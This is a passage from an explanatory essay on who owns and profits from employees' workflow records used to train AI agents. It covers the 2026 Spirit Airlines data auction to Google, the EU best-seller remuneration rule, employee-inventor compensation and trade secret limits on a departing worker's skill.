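Promises that protect workers have the same weakness. A buyer may agree not to identify anyone in the records, but the workers are usually not parties to the sale, so they may be unable to enforce the promise. The records may also pass to a later holder who never made it.

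### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit Airlines, a US low-cost carrier, closed in May 2026 after it failed to emerge from its second bankruptcy. Its lawyers then sold its remaining assets, including its internal records. The flight attendants' union found the planned data auction "buried in the Spirit Airlines bankruptcy filing", according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*.

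In August, Google won the bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' emails, chats and documents with a bid of $10 million. The runner-up, at $7.5 million, was Mercor, an AI recruiting company that also buys and licenses training data (Axios, *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, 2026). Google said it would use the records to improve its products and AI models.

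Spirit's asset list included about 100 million emails, 500 million items from Microsoft Teams, 17 million OneDrive items and 20.5 million SharePoint items. CX Today's *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*, citing the union's objection, also lists 1.09 million time-card records, 3.4 million payroll records, 175,658 employee records and 148,018 employee tax forms. GW Media Relations' *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) adds about 30 million lines of code and reports that the employee records went back to 1986. The sale left out 97.5 million passenger profiles.

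In a bankruptcy court filing quoted by Fortune's Joshua Hong (2026) in *‘Adding insult to injury’*, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA objected that the sale's privacy terms were designed for consumers, although the records were disproportionately about employees. Bankruptcy law helps explain this focus on consumers. A court can appoint an ombudsman to examine a sale of personal information, but the statute defines that information as what people provide when they obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use. This includes a passenger's home address but not a flight attendant's disciplinary file. The ombudsman in this case reported in October that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*.

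Google replied that it would receive no personal information, because a third party would first de-identify the records, removing or altering whatever linked them to a person. The union worried about a term in the agreement that required the process to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that links between records survive. If every message from one crew scheduler carries the code E4417 in place of her name, an AI model can connect her messages within a conversation, which makes the data more useful. But anyone who identifies her from one message can then identify her in all the others. The agreement also let Google pass the de-identified data to third parties if they accepted the same terms.

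Members of Congress took up the issue on 8 October in a letter that the Office of Rep. Hoyle (2026) published. Its signatories wanted Google and Spirit to:

- exclude employee information as far as possible, including time cards, payroll and Microsoft 365 content about flight attendants;
- agree a de-identification method with the affected workers;
- give sensitive records extra protection even after de-identification;
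- arrange an independent confidentiality review and limit later use and transfer;
- ban the profiling of identifiable groups of workers;
- exclude reports from voluntary safety programmes, since pilots and other staff may stop reporting hazards if they expect the reports to leak.

The union withdrew its objection on 9 November. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that Google had agreed to exclude health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. Google also accepted a stricter de-identification process, a ban on re-identifying anyone, and a review of the de-identified data by an independent assessor chosen together with the union. Vasile (2026), in *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data*, lists performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration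 filings as further exclusions.

The settlement met much of the letter's demand on sensitive files, but less on ordinary messages. Google still gets most of what it wanted, including millions of emails and Teams chats, the software code, and data on revenue and operations. On 17 November Judge Sean Lane approved the sale, finding that the procedures for preparing the data complied with data protection law.

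His approval is weak evidence about who should own workflow data, because the union had not contested Spirit's right to sell the data. The union said in its filing that it did not seek to prevent the bankrupt company "from monetizing data assets" and that its members' interest was in confidentiality. The members obtained better privacy terms, but reports of the settlement mention no payment to them for the records.

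The privacy terms also depend on Google and every later holder following them. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that each time such a data set "gets copied, licensed or breached", someone finds a way to connect the data points. The independent assessor can reduce that risk before the transfer but can do less about a breach five years later.

### What the records cost, and who was paid

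Google's bid comes to about 1.6 cents for each of the 637.5 million emails, Teams messages and files in the original list, or about $57 for each employee record. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), an unsigned blog post, cites a November court filing with much larger totals, including 1.9 billion emails. Those totals put the price below half a cent an item, although news reports of the judge's approval still used the lower count.

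A single auction by a company in liquidation is a poor measure of what such records are worth, because Spirit had to sell and Google only had to outbid Mercor. But the price stayed at $10 million after Google gave up the medical, disciplinary and payroll files, so either those files were worth little for training or the purchase was still a bargain without them. Strong privacy protection may therefore cost sellers less than they fear.

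The $10 million goes to the bankruptcy estate to pay Spirit's creditors. destinationCRM's *Spirit Sells Off Customer Data to Google* puts the airline's debts at about $8.1 billion, so the sale would cover about 0.12 per cent of them. In August, the union's president, Sara Nelson, said that Spirit still owed flight attendants accrued vacation and sick leave. They could therefore receive some of the money as creditors, but having written the emails gives them no claim to it.

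### The wider market in company records

Spirit is an unusually large company to sell such records, but small companies had been selling similar ones for months. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups close down, runs a marketplace called Asset Hub where they can sell code, emails and chat archives. One customer, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and work tickets, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

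Most of these sales have been small. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure's first deals, nearly 100 of them, recovered just over $1 million for founders, or around $10,000 each. By October the number of deals had passed 150, and the company expected to return more than $10 million by the end of the year. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto start-up, received about $25,000 for its code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

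Companies still in business attract higher offers. Eight days after the software company Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, Mercor offered it up to $300,000 for its chats, files and meeting transcripts. Warmly refused, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Brokers have pitched one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million to other firms, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). These pitches are not completed sales, but Protege, which helps companies sell data, handled deals worth at least $100 million in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

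Sales by operating companies matter more to the claims handler than sales by bankrupt ones. A Spirit flight attendant had already lost her job when the airline sold her emails, but an insurer can license its records while still employing the people who write them, helping a developer build a system that competes with them. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*, Mercor said it already arranges such licences and described the Spirit bid as "that same process applied to a bankruptcy estate".

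Buyers know little about the value of the data they are buying. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which builds practice environments for AI agents, says varied, detailed chats from one firm can be worth more than another firm's entire archive of chats, emails and calendars, according to Newsroom America. No company has published a test that compares training on such archives with the alternatives. Today's prices may reflect a rush to buy before competitors more than they reflect any measured benefit.

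Companies that want to buy recorded work make their offers to its legal owner. In June 2026 Google invited some independent Android developers to sell it copies of their apps' code and told them they would keep all their intellectual property, according to SmarterArticles, which cites a report by 404 Media. Two months later Google bid for 30 million lines of code from Spirit. The app developers could name a price or refuse, but Spirit's programmers could not, because their employer owned the code they had written.

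### The case for employer ownership

The argument that employers should own workflow data, and be free to sell it, rests on four premises:

1. The employer supplied the tools, the customers and the work itself.
2. Ownership encourages employers to invest in recording and organising the work.
3. A single owner can sell or use the records without obtaining thousands of consents.
4. The employer has already paid for the work through wages.

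The first is true in the insurer's case. Without its policies, the handler would have no claims to settle, and a record of her screen would be worth nothing. But a library does not own the copyright in a novel that someone writes on its computer. In *Reid*, the supply of tools was only one factor in deciding whether someone was an employee. The insurer's contribution justifies a share of the value, perhaps a large one, but the handler's judgement contributed to that value too.

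The investment premise depends on how the records came about. Spirit's staff wrote emails to run an airline, and would have written the same ones even if nobody could sell them. Brendan Mahony, whose company Sunset also sells the data of failed start-ups, compares such records to "wood shavings", according to SmarterArticles. Employers don't need an incentive to produce a by-product, though the prospect of a sale may encourage them to keep the records in good order and pay for de-identification.

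A programme like Meta's is different because recording screens costs money, and a company that had to share the proceeds might record less. But workers also invest. If the claims handler expects the insurer to use her best methods to train her replacement, she has less reason to develop them or to use them while being recorded. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that control of an asset should go to the side whose investment matters most to its value. By that standard, the insurer has a good claim to the recording system and a weaker one to the judgement recorded in it.

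The consent premise is the most practical. Tracing everyone behind Spirit's 175,658 employee records, some from 1986, could easily have cost more per record than the $57 each brought in. Consent is even harder to get for emails, since one thread may have ten authors, and if one refuses, deleting their messages can make the rest unintelligible.

This is a good argument against giving every worker a veto, but it does not follow that the employer should keep all the money. Under a liability rule, the insurer could use the records without asking anybody and pay a fixed fee into a fund for its staff. A union can also negotiate for everyone at once, though most American workers don't have one. The flight attendants' union reached its agreement with Google within three months of the auction.

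The wage premise is the most intuitively persuasive. If the insurer turns one of the handler's letters into a template, few people would say it owes her a second payment. The insurer also pays her salary when her letters are useless, so it bears the risk and can reasonably expect the gains.

Training an agent differs from reusing a letter because it can reduce what the worker earns later. In the earlier bargaining example, her pay fell from $8,000 to $6,500 a month because an agent could do part of her job, which no template would do. A new recruit who knows about the recording can at least ask for a higher salary in return, if another insurer would hire her without recording her work. People whose records are already in the archive had no such chance. A Spirit scheduler who took the job in 2009 agreed to a wage long before any AI company would have paid for her emails.

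## Extra pay for authors and inventors whose work the employer owns

Some laws let an employer own and use what its staff create, but require it to pay them extra if the work turns out to be worth far more than they were paid. This is close to a liability rule. Under an ordinary one, however, an insurer would pay each time it used its claims handler's letters, while most of these laws require extra pay only when the gap between value and pay is large.

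The EU has a rule on extra pay for authors, and many countries have one for inventors, but the US has neither. American authors can end a transfer of copyright after 35 years, but not for works made for hire.

### The European best-seller rule

Article 20 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) lets authors and performers claim "additional, appropriate and fair remuneration" if their agreed pay "turns out to be disproportionately low" compared with all the later revenues from their work. They can claim it from the company they contracted with, or from whoever has since acquired the rights. Lawyers call this the best-seller rule, after the novelist who sells a book for a small lump sum before it becomes a best-seller.

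Authors cannot waive the right by contract, but a collective agreement with a comparable mechanism replaces it. Article 19 also requires the company to tell authors, at least once a year, how it has used their work and what it has earned from it. Member states may drop this duty for authors who contributed little, unless they need the information for an Article 20 claim.

Germany has had a similar rule since 1965. The cameraman of the film *Das Boot* received a lump sum of €104,303. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that pay was too low if it was less than half of a fair amount, and he received a further €462,000.

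Rättzén argues that the best-seller rule can also help workers whose reports, designs or articles train AI. The EU had music and film in mind when it adopted the rule, but the wording is broad. He sets out twelve questions for a court, which come down to five steps:

1. Check that the employment contract counts as a contract for the exploitation of the worker's rights.
2. Find a relevant act in the EU, such as copying her work onto a server there.
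3. Estimate what the work is worth as training data, including any costs it saves the employer.
4. Separate her contribution from those of colleagues, other data and the engineers.
5. Compare the result with her pay, and award more only if the gap is clear and significant.

He expects successful claims to be rare. Journalists, illustrators and specialists have the best chance, and administrative staff have a poor one. A claims handler probably falls somewhere between these groups.

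### Whether employees can claim

During the negotiations, Sweden proposed excluding employment contracts. Other member states refused, because companies could then avoid the rule by relabelling their contracts. Sweden later concluded that the rule covers employees, so Rättzén is probably right on the general point.

Rättzén acknowledges a difficulty in countries such as the Netherlands, where the employer owns the copyright by default. No contract transfers it, so a court may find no agreement to adjust. He suggests treating the employment contract itself as that agreement. If courts disagree, a Dutch claims handler could not seek extra pay, while a Belgian one doing the same job could.

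In-house use is a bigger problem for his argument, because an insurer that trains an agent for its own claims office doesn't sell it. The directive's preamble suggests that authors don't need protection from an end user who does not exploit the work, and gives some employment contracts as an example. Rättzén answers that saved wages are a real gain and that nothing in the directive excludes internal use. However, the European Commission's first draft compared an author's pay with "revenues and benefits", and the final text mentions only revenues. An insurer could argue that lower costs are a benefit and therefore no longer count. German law still refers to "proceeds and benefits", which gives a German claims handler a better argument than those in most other countries. Her case would also be stronger if the insurer sold her letters or rented the agent to other companies, since it would then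 earn revenue from them.

The insurer might also rely on an exception in EU copyright law that lets anyone with lawful access copy works for data mining, unless the rightsholder objects. Rättzén replies that the employer's lawful access usually comes from the employment contract, and that permission to copy does not cancel a duty to pay.

### Programmers and behavioural traces

Rättzén writes that Articles 18 to 20 of the European Union's directive do not exclude any category of work. This is wrong for software, because Article 23(2) requires member states to exclude authors of computer programs from all the rights in those articles. A programmer whose code trains a coding agent can claim neither extra pay nor an annual report. The exclusion probably also covers her design notes, because EU law treats preparatory design material as part of a program, but not her emails.

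The exclusion matters because programmers otherwise fit Rättzén's argument well. Employers hire them to produce valuable work, and AI can learn from that work to do more of their job.

The rule also applies only to material that copyright protects, so the claims handler gets nothing for her keystrokes and clicks, and perhaps nothing for a routine letter she assembled from a template. A developer might pay mainly for the behavioural traces, and the handler would have no claim to that part of the price.

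### How the apportionment changes the payment

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent saves a European insurer €2 million a year. A court accepts that savings count and credits 30% of them to the records of 200 claims handlers, and the rest to the underlying model, the engineers and other data. The handlers' share is €600,000 a year, so at most €3,000 a year per handler is in dispute. The table shows how this maximum changes with the assumptions.

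| Assumption | Maximum per worker per year |
|---|---|
| The court credits 10% to the records | €1,000 |
| The court credits 30% | €3,000 |
| The court credits 60% | €6,000 |
| 30%, but half of that comes from clicks and keystrokes | €1,500 |
| 30%, but the records come from 2,000 workers | €300 |
| 30%, with half of it credited to the best 20 handlers | €15,000 for each of the 20, €1,667 for each of the others |

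A court choosing between 10% and 60% would ideally compare an agent trained on the records with one trained without them. Dividing the credit among individuals is harder. Suppose the agent needs records from any 100 of the 200 handlers and gains nothing from more. Removing any one handler's records then changes nothing, so each handler's contribution appears to be zero, even though removing everyone's records would lose the whole €600,000.

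The Shapley value, a method from game theory that Rättzén discusses, avoids this result. It imagines the workers adding their records one at a time, and averages what each person adds over every possible order. For worker *i* among *n* workers,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where *S* runs over every group that leaves her out and *v(S)* is the value of an agent trained on that group's records. In the example, only the hundredth person to join adds anything, and that person adds €600,000. Each handler has a 1 in 200 chance of being hundredth, so each receives €3,000.

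An exact calculation would require the value of an agent for every possible group, and 200 people form about 10^60 groups. Rättzén therefore suggests testing a sample of groups, or counting records and treating similar ones as equally valuable. In his example, 100 journalists write 20,000 articles, which a media company uses to train a system that earns €4 million a year. He divides the revenue by the number of articles and gets €200 per article, or €40,000 per journalist. This credits all the revenue to the articles and none to the model, the engineers or the computing power. If the articles were credited with 30% of the revenue, each journalist's share would be €12,000.

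Rättzén proposes a range for the price. The floor is the data's share of the cost of building the system, and the ceiling is the revenue or savings it makes possible. The court then asks what the employer would have paid for a licence if it did not already own the work. He thinks a worker should usually get less than an outside seller, because she has already received a wage.

### What the salary already covers

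Rättzén accepts that nobody should receive two payments for the same work. But he doubts that a salary for writing letters also covers their use as training data if neither side had that use in mind.

The result depends heavily on how much of the salary a court counts. If the claims handler earns €50,000 and fair pay would include the full €3,000, she has received 94% of the fair amount. Her claim then fails under the *Das Boot* test, and would succeed only if her letters were worth more than €50,000 a year on top of her salary. If the court decides instead that just 5% of her salary, €2,500, paid for the rights in her letters, fair payment for those rights would be €5,500. She has received 45% of that, so she wins. Germany has since changed its wording to match the directive, so its courts may now accept a smaller gap, but they would still have to decide how much of the salary to count.

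Rättzén would probably object to the second calculation. He argues that when writing is incidental to a job, extra pay for the data would change the contract. This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't cover many of the workers whose records employers are most likely to use for automation.

Employers can weaken future claims by stating in new contracts that they will train AI on the work. Such a clause does not waive the right to extra pay, but it makes it easier to argue that the salary already covers the training. Rättzén also suggests redundancy payments for people whose work trained their replacement. Article 20 compensates workers for the value of their work, not for harm to them, so losing a job does not in itself give a worker a claim.

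People who signed their contracts long ago have a better argument that nobody foresaw AI training, but Article 20 may not cover them. Ann Wolff designed a snowball-shaped candle holder for the Swedish glassmaker Kosta Boda, which has sold more than 15 million of them since 1973. Sweden applies Article 20 only to agreements made from 2003 onwards, and the company refused to adjust her agreement, according to DLA Piper's *How far that little candle throws its beam* (2024). She then sued her former employer for 15 million kronor in unpaid royalties, according to the National Artists' Organisation's *Artist sues Orrefors Kosta Boda* (2024).

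### Training outside the EU

Choosing American law in the contract does not let an employer avoid Article 20, but training the agent in America may. The article concerns only European copyright, which covers only copying done in the EU. If the insurer's American staff copy the letters onto an American server, the claims handler may have no right to extra pay, even if she works in Munich.

Rättzén recognises this loophole and hopes that courts will close it. In a 2017 patent case, an English court found infringement in the UK even though the defendant had analysed British blood samples abroad. The judge said that any other result would make such patents too easy to avoid. A court could apply similar reasoning to an agent that a company trains in Texas and uses in Munich. But copyright covers copying rather than use, so the worker might have to show that the agent's weights contain a copy of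 her letters.

The rule could also help people outside the EU. Since copyright is national, a claims handler in Ohio might have a claim if the insurer trained its agent in Dublin. The court would have to value the European part of the use. If that part were a fifth of the total, the €3,000 would fall to €600.

### How inventors are paid

Germany's 1957 employee-invention law is among the most generous to employees. The employee initially owns the invention, and an employer that claims it must pay reasonable compensation, even if the invention is only modestly successful.

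Official guidelines make the amount fairly predictable. A common method multiplies the product's sales by a normal royalty rate and by the employee's share. Sales of €10 million, a 2% royalty and a 15% share would produce €30,000. The share depends on who set the problem, how the employee solved it and her position. A head of research gets a smaller share than a technician because she is already paid to invent. The guidelines thus set out in advance how salary counts, which Article 20 leaves to the judge. Dietmar Harhoff and Karin Hoisl surveyed about 3,350 German inventors and concluded in 2007 that the law creates substantial rewards for productive ones.

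The UK sets a much higher bar. An employee whose invention belongs to the employer from the start can claim a "fair share" only if the invention has been of "outstanding benefit" to the employer. Ian Shanks worked for a Unilever research subsidiary in the 1980s and invented a technology for measuring blood glucose. The subsidiary transferred the rights to Unilever for £100, and Unilever eventually made a net £24.3 million from the patents, according to UKSCBlog's *New Judgment* (2019).

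Shanks applied for compensation in 2006. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, a hearing officer rejected the claim in 2013 because the benefit was not outstanding for a business of Unilever's size, and two courts also refused him compensation. The Supreme Court allowed his appeal in 2019. It compared the patents with others from the same research company, a test quoted in *Shanks v Unilever Plc and Others*, rather than with Unilever's total profits. IPKat's *UKSC finds Unilever is not too big to pay* (2019) describes the principle as being that no employer should be "too big to pay".

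Shanks received £2 million, which was 5% of the invention's value, adjusted for time, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A big day for employee-inventors* (2019). His was only the second successful employee claim under the Patents Act 1977. Clarke (2019), in *Shanks v Unilever*, warns that corporate groups that employ their inventors in a small subsidiary may restructure because of the ruling.

Japan has moved from large court awards towards compensation set by company rules. Shuji Nakamura received ¥20,000 from his employer, Nichia, for an invention behind the blue LED. In 2004 a Tokyo court ordered Nichia to pay him ¥20 billion, and the two sides settled the next year for about ¥840 million. A 2015 reform lets employers own inventions from the outset if their rules provide for it. Courts must now give weight to how the company set the inventor's compensation, including whether it consulted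 staff.

China sets minimum payments that apply when the company and the inventor have not agreed on other terms. Since 2024 these have included 4,000 yuan for each invention patent and a share of the profits if the company uses the patent.

### Many small contributions

Extra pay is much easier to work out for an invention than for a year of claims letters. A patent names its inventors and often covers a product with known sales. Hundreds of people contributed to the insurer's agent, most of them replaceable, and the savings from it are an estimate.

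At the 5% share Shanks received, each claims handler credited with €3,000 of value a year would get €150, too little to justify a 13-year court case like his. The best-seller rule has had little effect even in the industries it was written for. A study for the European Parliament found that such clauses mostly help authors who already have the power to renegotiate, and Dutch researchers found that authors in the Netherlands rarely use the Dutch clause. Authors fear that companies will stop hiring them, and an employee who sues her current employer has at least as much to fear.

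Group claims would help. Article 20 allows authors' representatives to claim, so a union could combine all 200 cases and pay for one expert valuation. A payment set by law would be simpler still. Rättzén considers a compulsory licence more balanced than a right to refuse, though he would leave the amount to negotiation. A law could instead set a fee per record or a percentage of savings, and cover code and behavioural traces. This would pay an excellent claims handler little more than a careless one, but it would remove the need to calculate 10^60 combinations.

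Even the full €3,000 would not make up for the pay she can lose because of an agent. In the earlier bargaining example, her pay fell by $1,500 a month, which over a year is several times the €3,000. The annual report under Article 19 may be worth more to her than the payment, because it could show her and her union how the insurer uses the letters and what it earns from them. They would need to know this before negotiating a price.

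## Trade secrets and the skill a worker may take away

When the claims handler leaves for a rival insurer, copyright prevents her from copying her old letters but not from using what she learned by writing them. Trade secret law might prevent that use, because it protects information rather than wording. It binds her after she leaves even if she never signed a non-compete clause, and it may also protect the AI agent that her old employer trained on her work.

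### What counts as a trade secret

The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers almost any business or technical information, including methods and procedures, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, breaks the definition into three tests:

- The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
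- Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because it is secret.

Suppose the insurer pays water claims under $3,000 without an inspection if the customer has held a policy for five years. It worked out this limit from a decade of losses, shows it only to claims staff, and makes them sign confidentiality agreements. A rival that learned the limit could skip the research, so the limit probably qualifies as a trade secret. It would not qualify if the insurer printed it in a brochure, or if every insurer used the same one.

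A trade secret is weaker than a patent because it gives no monopoly. A rival may work out the same limit from its own claims, or by studying how the insurer treats its customers. The insurer can sue only for misappropriation. Misappropriation includes obtaining the secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy. It also includes using or disclosing the secret without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through such means. Because having reason to know is enough, the claims handler's new employer can be liable as well as the handler.

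The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets nearly identical tests. It defines a trade secret's "holder" as any person or company that lawfully controls it.

### Where courts draw the line

Trade secret law does not cover a worker's general skill and knowledge. Courts in all fifty US states accept this limit, according to *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (Hrdy, 2019). The European directive likewise gives no ground for limiting workers' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". But general skill is hard to distinguish from trade secrets when the same person has both.

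In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let a chemist use formulas from his old job in his new one. Alvin Greenberg had been the chief chemist at a maker of cleaning products, where he analysed competitors' products and developed similar formulas. He then joined one of the company's customers, which began making the products itself. The court found that his former employer had not confided the formulas to him and that he had developed them with his own technical skill.

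The Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999) is closer to the claims handler's situation. Three employees left an insurance agency for a rival and solicited its clients. One of them, Darwin Rieck, said he knew his fifty largest clients well enough to need no list. The trial judge therefore awarded the agency $5,969.50, half of the commissions on his smaller accounts, and nothing for the fifty he had memorised. The higher courts disagreed, holding that a client list that qualifies as a trade secret is still one when an employee has memorised it.

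In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court went further and restrained a manager before he had used any trade secrets. William Redmond had run PepsiCo's Californian business and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year when Quaker hired him to help run its competing drinks brands. The court thought he could not avoid relying on those plans, and kept him out of the new job until May 1995. Lawyers call this reasoning "inevitable disclosure". California's courts reject it, and the federal trade secret statute of 2016 forbids injunctions that stop someone from taking a job, or that restrict the job merely because of what the person knows. Employers can still try the argument under some other states' laws.

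These decisions are hard to reconcile. Greenberg could use secret formulas because he had created them, but today a worker in his position usually could not. Under the *Restatement of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of US case law, valuable information that results from a worker's assigned duties belongs to the employer, even if she produced it with her own knowledge and skill (Murphy 2021, *How Can A Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs?*). States also differ on customer lists. In the year of the *Nowogroski* ruling, a New York court remained reluctant to protect customer names (Carlson 2019, *Trade Secret Law*).

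Hrdy blames part of the confusion on the many courts that check only whether the information is known outside the company or whether the worker knew it before she took the job. If neither is true, they treat it as the employer's secret. They miss a category that older cases recognised, which is secret information that a worker needs to continue in her profession.

The result also depends on how someone describes the knowledge, and in a lawsuit the insurer's lawyers will write the description. The same piece of the claims handler's judgement could sound like general skill if described as "Be wary of invoices that look too tidy", but like a secret if described as "Reject invoices from this plumber if the labour charge is a round number".

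European courts disagree on a similar point. The directive excludes workers' skills from the definition of a trade secret only in its preamble, which is not binding. According to Korycińska-Rządca (2026), in *Balancing Interests in Trade Secrets Protection under EU Law*, Polish courts follow the preamble, while courts in Germany, France, Denmark, Norway and Sweden weigh the two sides' interests. She thinks weighing interests fits the text better. That approach makes it harder for a worker to predict the outcome before changing jobs.

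### How employers gained control of know-how

American courts strengthened employers' claims to workers' knowledge between 1800 and 1930, as the legal historian Catherine Fisk describes in *Working Knowledge* (2009). Early in that period, skilled workers usually regarded what they knew as their own and took it to their next workshop. By the end, courts treated much of the same knowledge as an asset of the firm.

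The courts changed direction gradually, and they sometimes disagreed. In 1892 a New York court ruled for the Eastman company, later Eastman Kodak, against former employees who had helped develop its secrets. Ten years later an Ohio court took the opposite view, holding that a man could use "all that he may discover by industry and ingenuity" unless he had agreed to sell it. Murphy warns against treating the Ohio case as a settled rule, partly because its result may have depended on the absence of a contract.

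Most employers of skilled staff have since filled that gap by requiring them to sign confidentiality and invention-assignment agreements. The law professor Orly Lobel argues in *The New Cognitive Property* (2015) that these agreements, combined with trade secret law and non-compete clauses, let companies control skills and ideas that no patent or copyright would cover.

### When a model holds the skill too

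Courts have had several reasons for letting workers take their skill with them. A worker can't leave her skill behind when she resigns, and she needs it to earn a living. The public also benefits when experienced people can move to better employers or start their own firms. In an 1869 case that Korycińska-Rządca quotes, an English judge said public policy requires that "every man shall be at liberty to work for himself".

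An AI agent lets the insurer keep a copy of some of the claims handler's judgement after she leaves, but the reasons for letting her use that judgement still apply.

As the law stands, the insurer can protect the agent as a trade secret while the worker keeps her skill. The model's weights can qualify because they are valuable, rivals don't have them, and the insurer can easily restrict access to them. A skill file can qualify as well, because the Ninth Circuit's instruction allows a new combination of facts to be a secret even if every fact in it is public. A trade secret is not exclusive, so the worker can keep using her own skill without conflicting with the insurer's ownership of the agent.

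In the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, the general-skill rule gives her a liberty, so the insurer cannot stop her from using her skill. It gives her no claim against the insurer, so she cannot stop it from copying that skill or demand payment. The lack of a claim mattered little when nobody could copy skill cheaply. Now the insurer can obey the rule and still destroy most of her skill's market value by copying it.

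Recording her work may also reduce what she can take with her. An employer that sues over trade secrets has to identify them, which is difficult when the knowledge is tacit. If the insurer has turned a year of her decisions into a file of 200 numbered rules, its lawyers have a list to compare with her work at the rival. A court that asks only whether outsiders know those rules may decide that they are secrets. A court that follows Hrdy would also ask whether a claims handler needs them to do the job for any employer. The file could also help her if most of its rules are standard practice among experienced handlers.

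The insurer's decisions about the agent also affect its own secrets. Suppose it sells the recordings to a company that trains an agent on them and rents it to any insurer. If renters can lawfully learn the $3,000 limit by submitting test claims, the limit will soon stop being secret. The handler may then use it freely, but it won't add to her wage because every rival will already have it.

Technical change can make a trade secret worthless even if nobody reveals it. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, discusses CreateAI's Texas lawsuit against Bot Auto, a company founded by CreateAI's former chief executive. CreateAI, which once developed self-driving lorries, claims that its methods of sorting and labelling road data for training are trade secrets. Such methods can be expensive to develop but of little use for the next generation of models. An insurer's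 scheme for labelling claims could become obsolete in the same way, but a claims handler's judgement would probably still be useful to an employer that needed people to check the results.

An employer might also invoke secrecy when staff ask what the agent learned from them. This excuse is weaker in the EU because, under the directive, workers' representatives may lawfully obtain secrets through their legal rights to information and consultation, though they may have to keep those secrets confidential. The directive also protects a worker who discloses a secret to her representatives when they need it to do their job.

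### The claims handler at a rival insurer

If the claims handler takes no files to the rival and does the same job from memory, most of what she does is lawful, but her use of particular facts and rules may not be. The legal risk is greater if she brings the prompt files she wrote for her old employer's AI assistant. The table gives the likely position in the US if she has signed no non-compete clause.

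| What she uses | From memory | In a copied prompt file |
|---|---|---|
| How to read a policy or calm an angry caller | Free to use | No secret, but the old employer may own the wording |
| A habit of checking invoices that look too tidy | Probably free | Disputed if the file turns the habit into detailed rules |
| The name of a plumber who pads his invoices | A secret if rivals could not easily learn it | The same, but easier to prove |
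| The $3,000 limit for paying without inspection | Probably a secret | Probably a secret, with strong evidence of copying |

Under *Nowogroski*, memory is no defence for the last two items. Taking files is still much riskier. Rieck could remember fifty clients, but a prompt file can hold thousands of details that nobody would remember. Copying it may breach the worker's contract and her duty of secrecy, and such breaches are improper means under the federal definition. In the EU, unauthorised copying of a file that contains a secret is unlawful even if she never opens the copy. The insurer probably also owns the copyright in her prompts.

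She could instead write new prompts at the rival, using her general skill. Copyright would not prevent this, since it doesn't protect methods. She would have to leave out the $3,000 limit and any other trade secrets, and she might find it hard to separate her own judgement from the old insurer's rules.

Murphy would let her take the files. He proposes to treat everything an employee creates at work as general skill and knowledge, which she could use in almost any form without facing a trade secret claim. The employer would keep its patents and registered copyrights, so an insurer could still object to copies of prompts it had registered. Murphy also expects some employers to respond by bringing contract or computer misuse claims, or by replacing employees with contractors. Companies could also object that if the handler's job were to set the $3,000 limit, she could take it to a competitor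 the day after finishing it.

A worker's use of AI can also create evidence against her. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports that the hospitality app Dorsia sued a former engineer in November 2026 after he joined a rival start-up. Dorsia alleged that he planned his departure on a Claude account the company paid for, and ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information. These are allegations, but they show why a work account is a bad place to keep prompts a worker hopes to use elsewhere.

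The rival insurer is harder to hold liable, because merely hiring someone who knows secrets is not enough. In June, for example, a federal judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI against OpenAI, which had hired some of xAI's staff. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

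The rival takes a bigger risk if it records her too. Suppose she applies the $3,000 limit out of habit, and the rival trains its own agent on her decisions. The old insurer's secret is now in the rival's model and hard to remove. If the rival keeps using the model after learning this, it could be liable. A careful employer might avoid recording new recruits for their first few months, or might hire fewer people from competitors. Hiring fewer would leave experienced workers with worse outside options, even where the law lets them move.

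### Can a worker hold a secret against her employer?

In principle, a worker can hold a trade secret, since both the federal and the European definitions allow an individual to hold one. Under the *Restatement*'s default rule, an idea belongs to whoever conceived it, and the employer owns only what comes from the worker's assigned duties.

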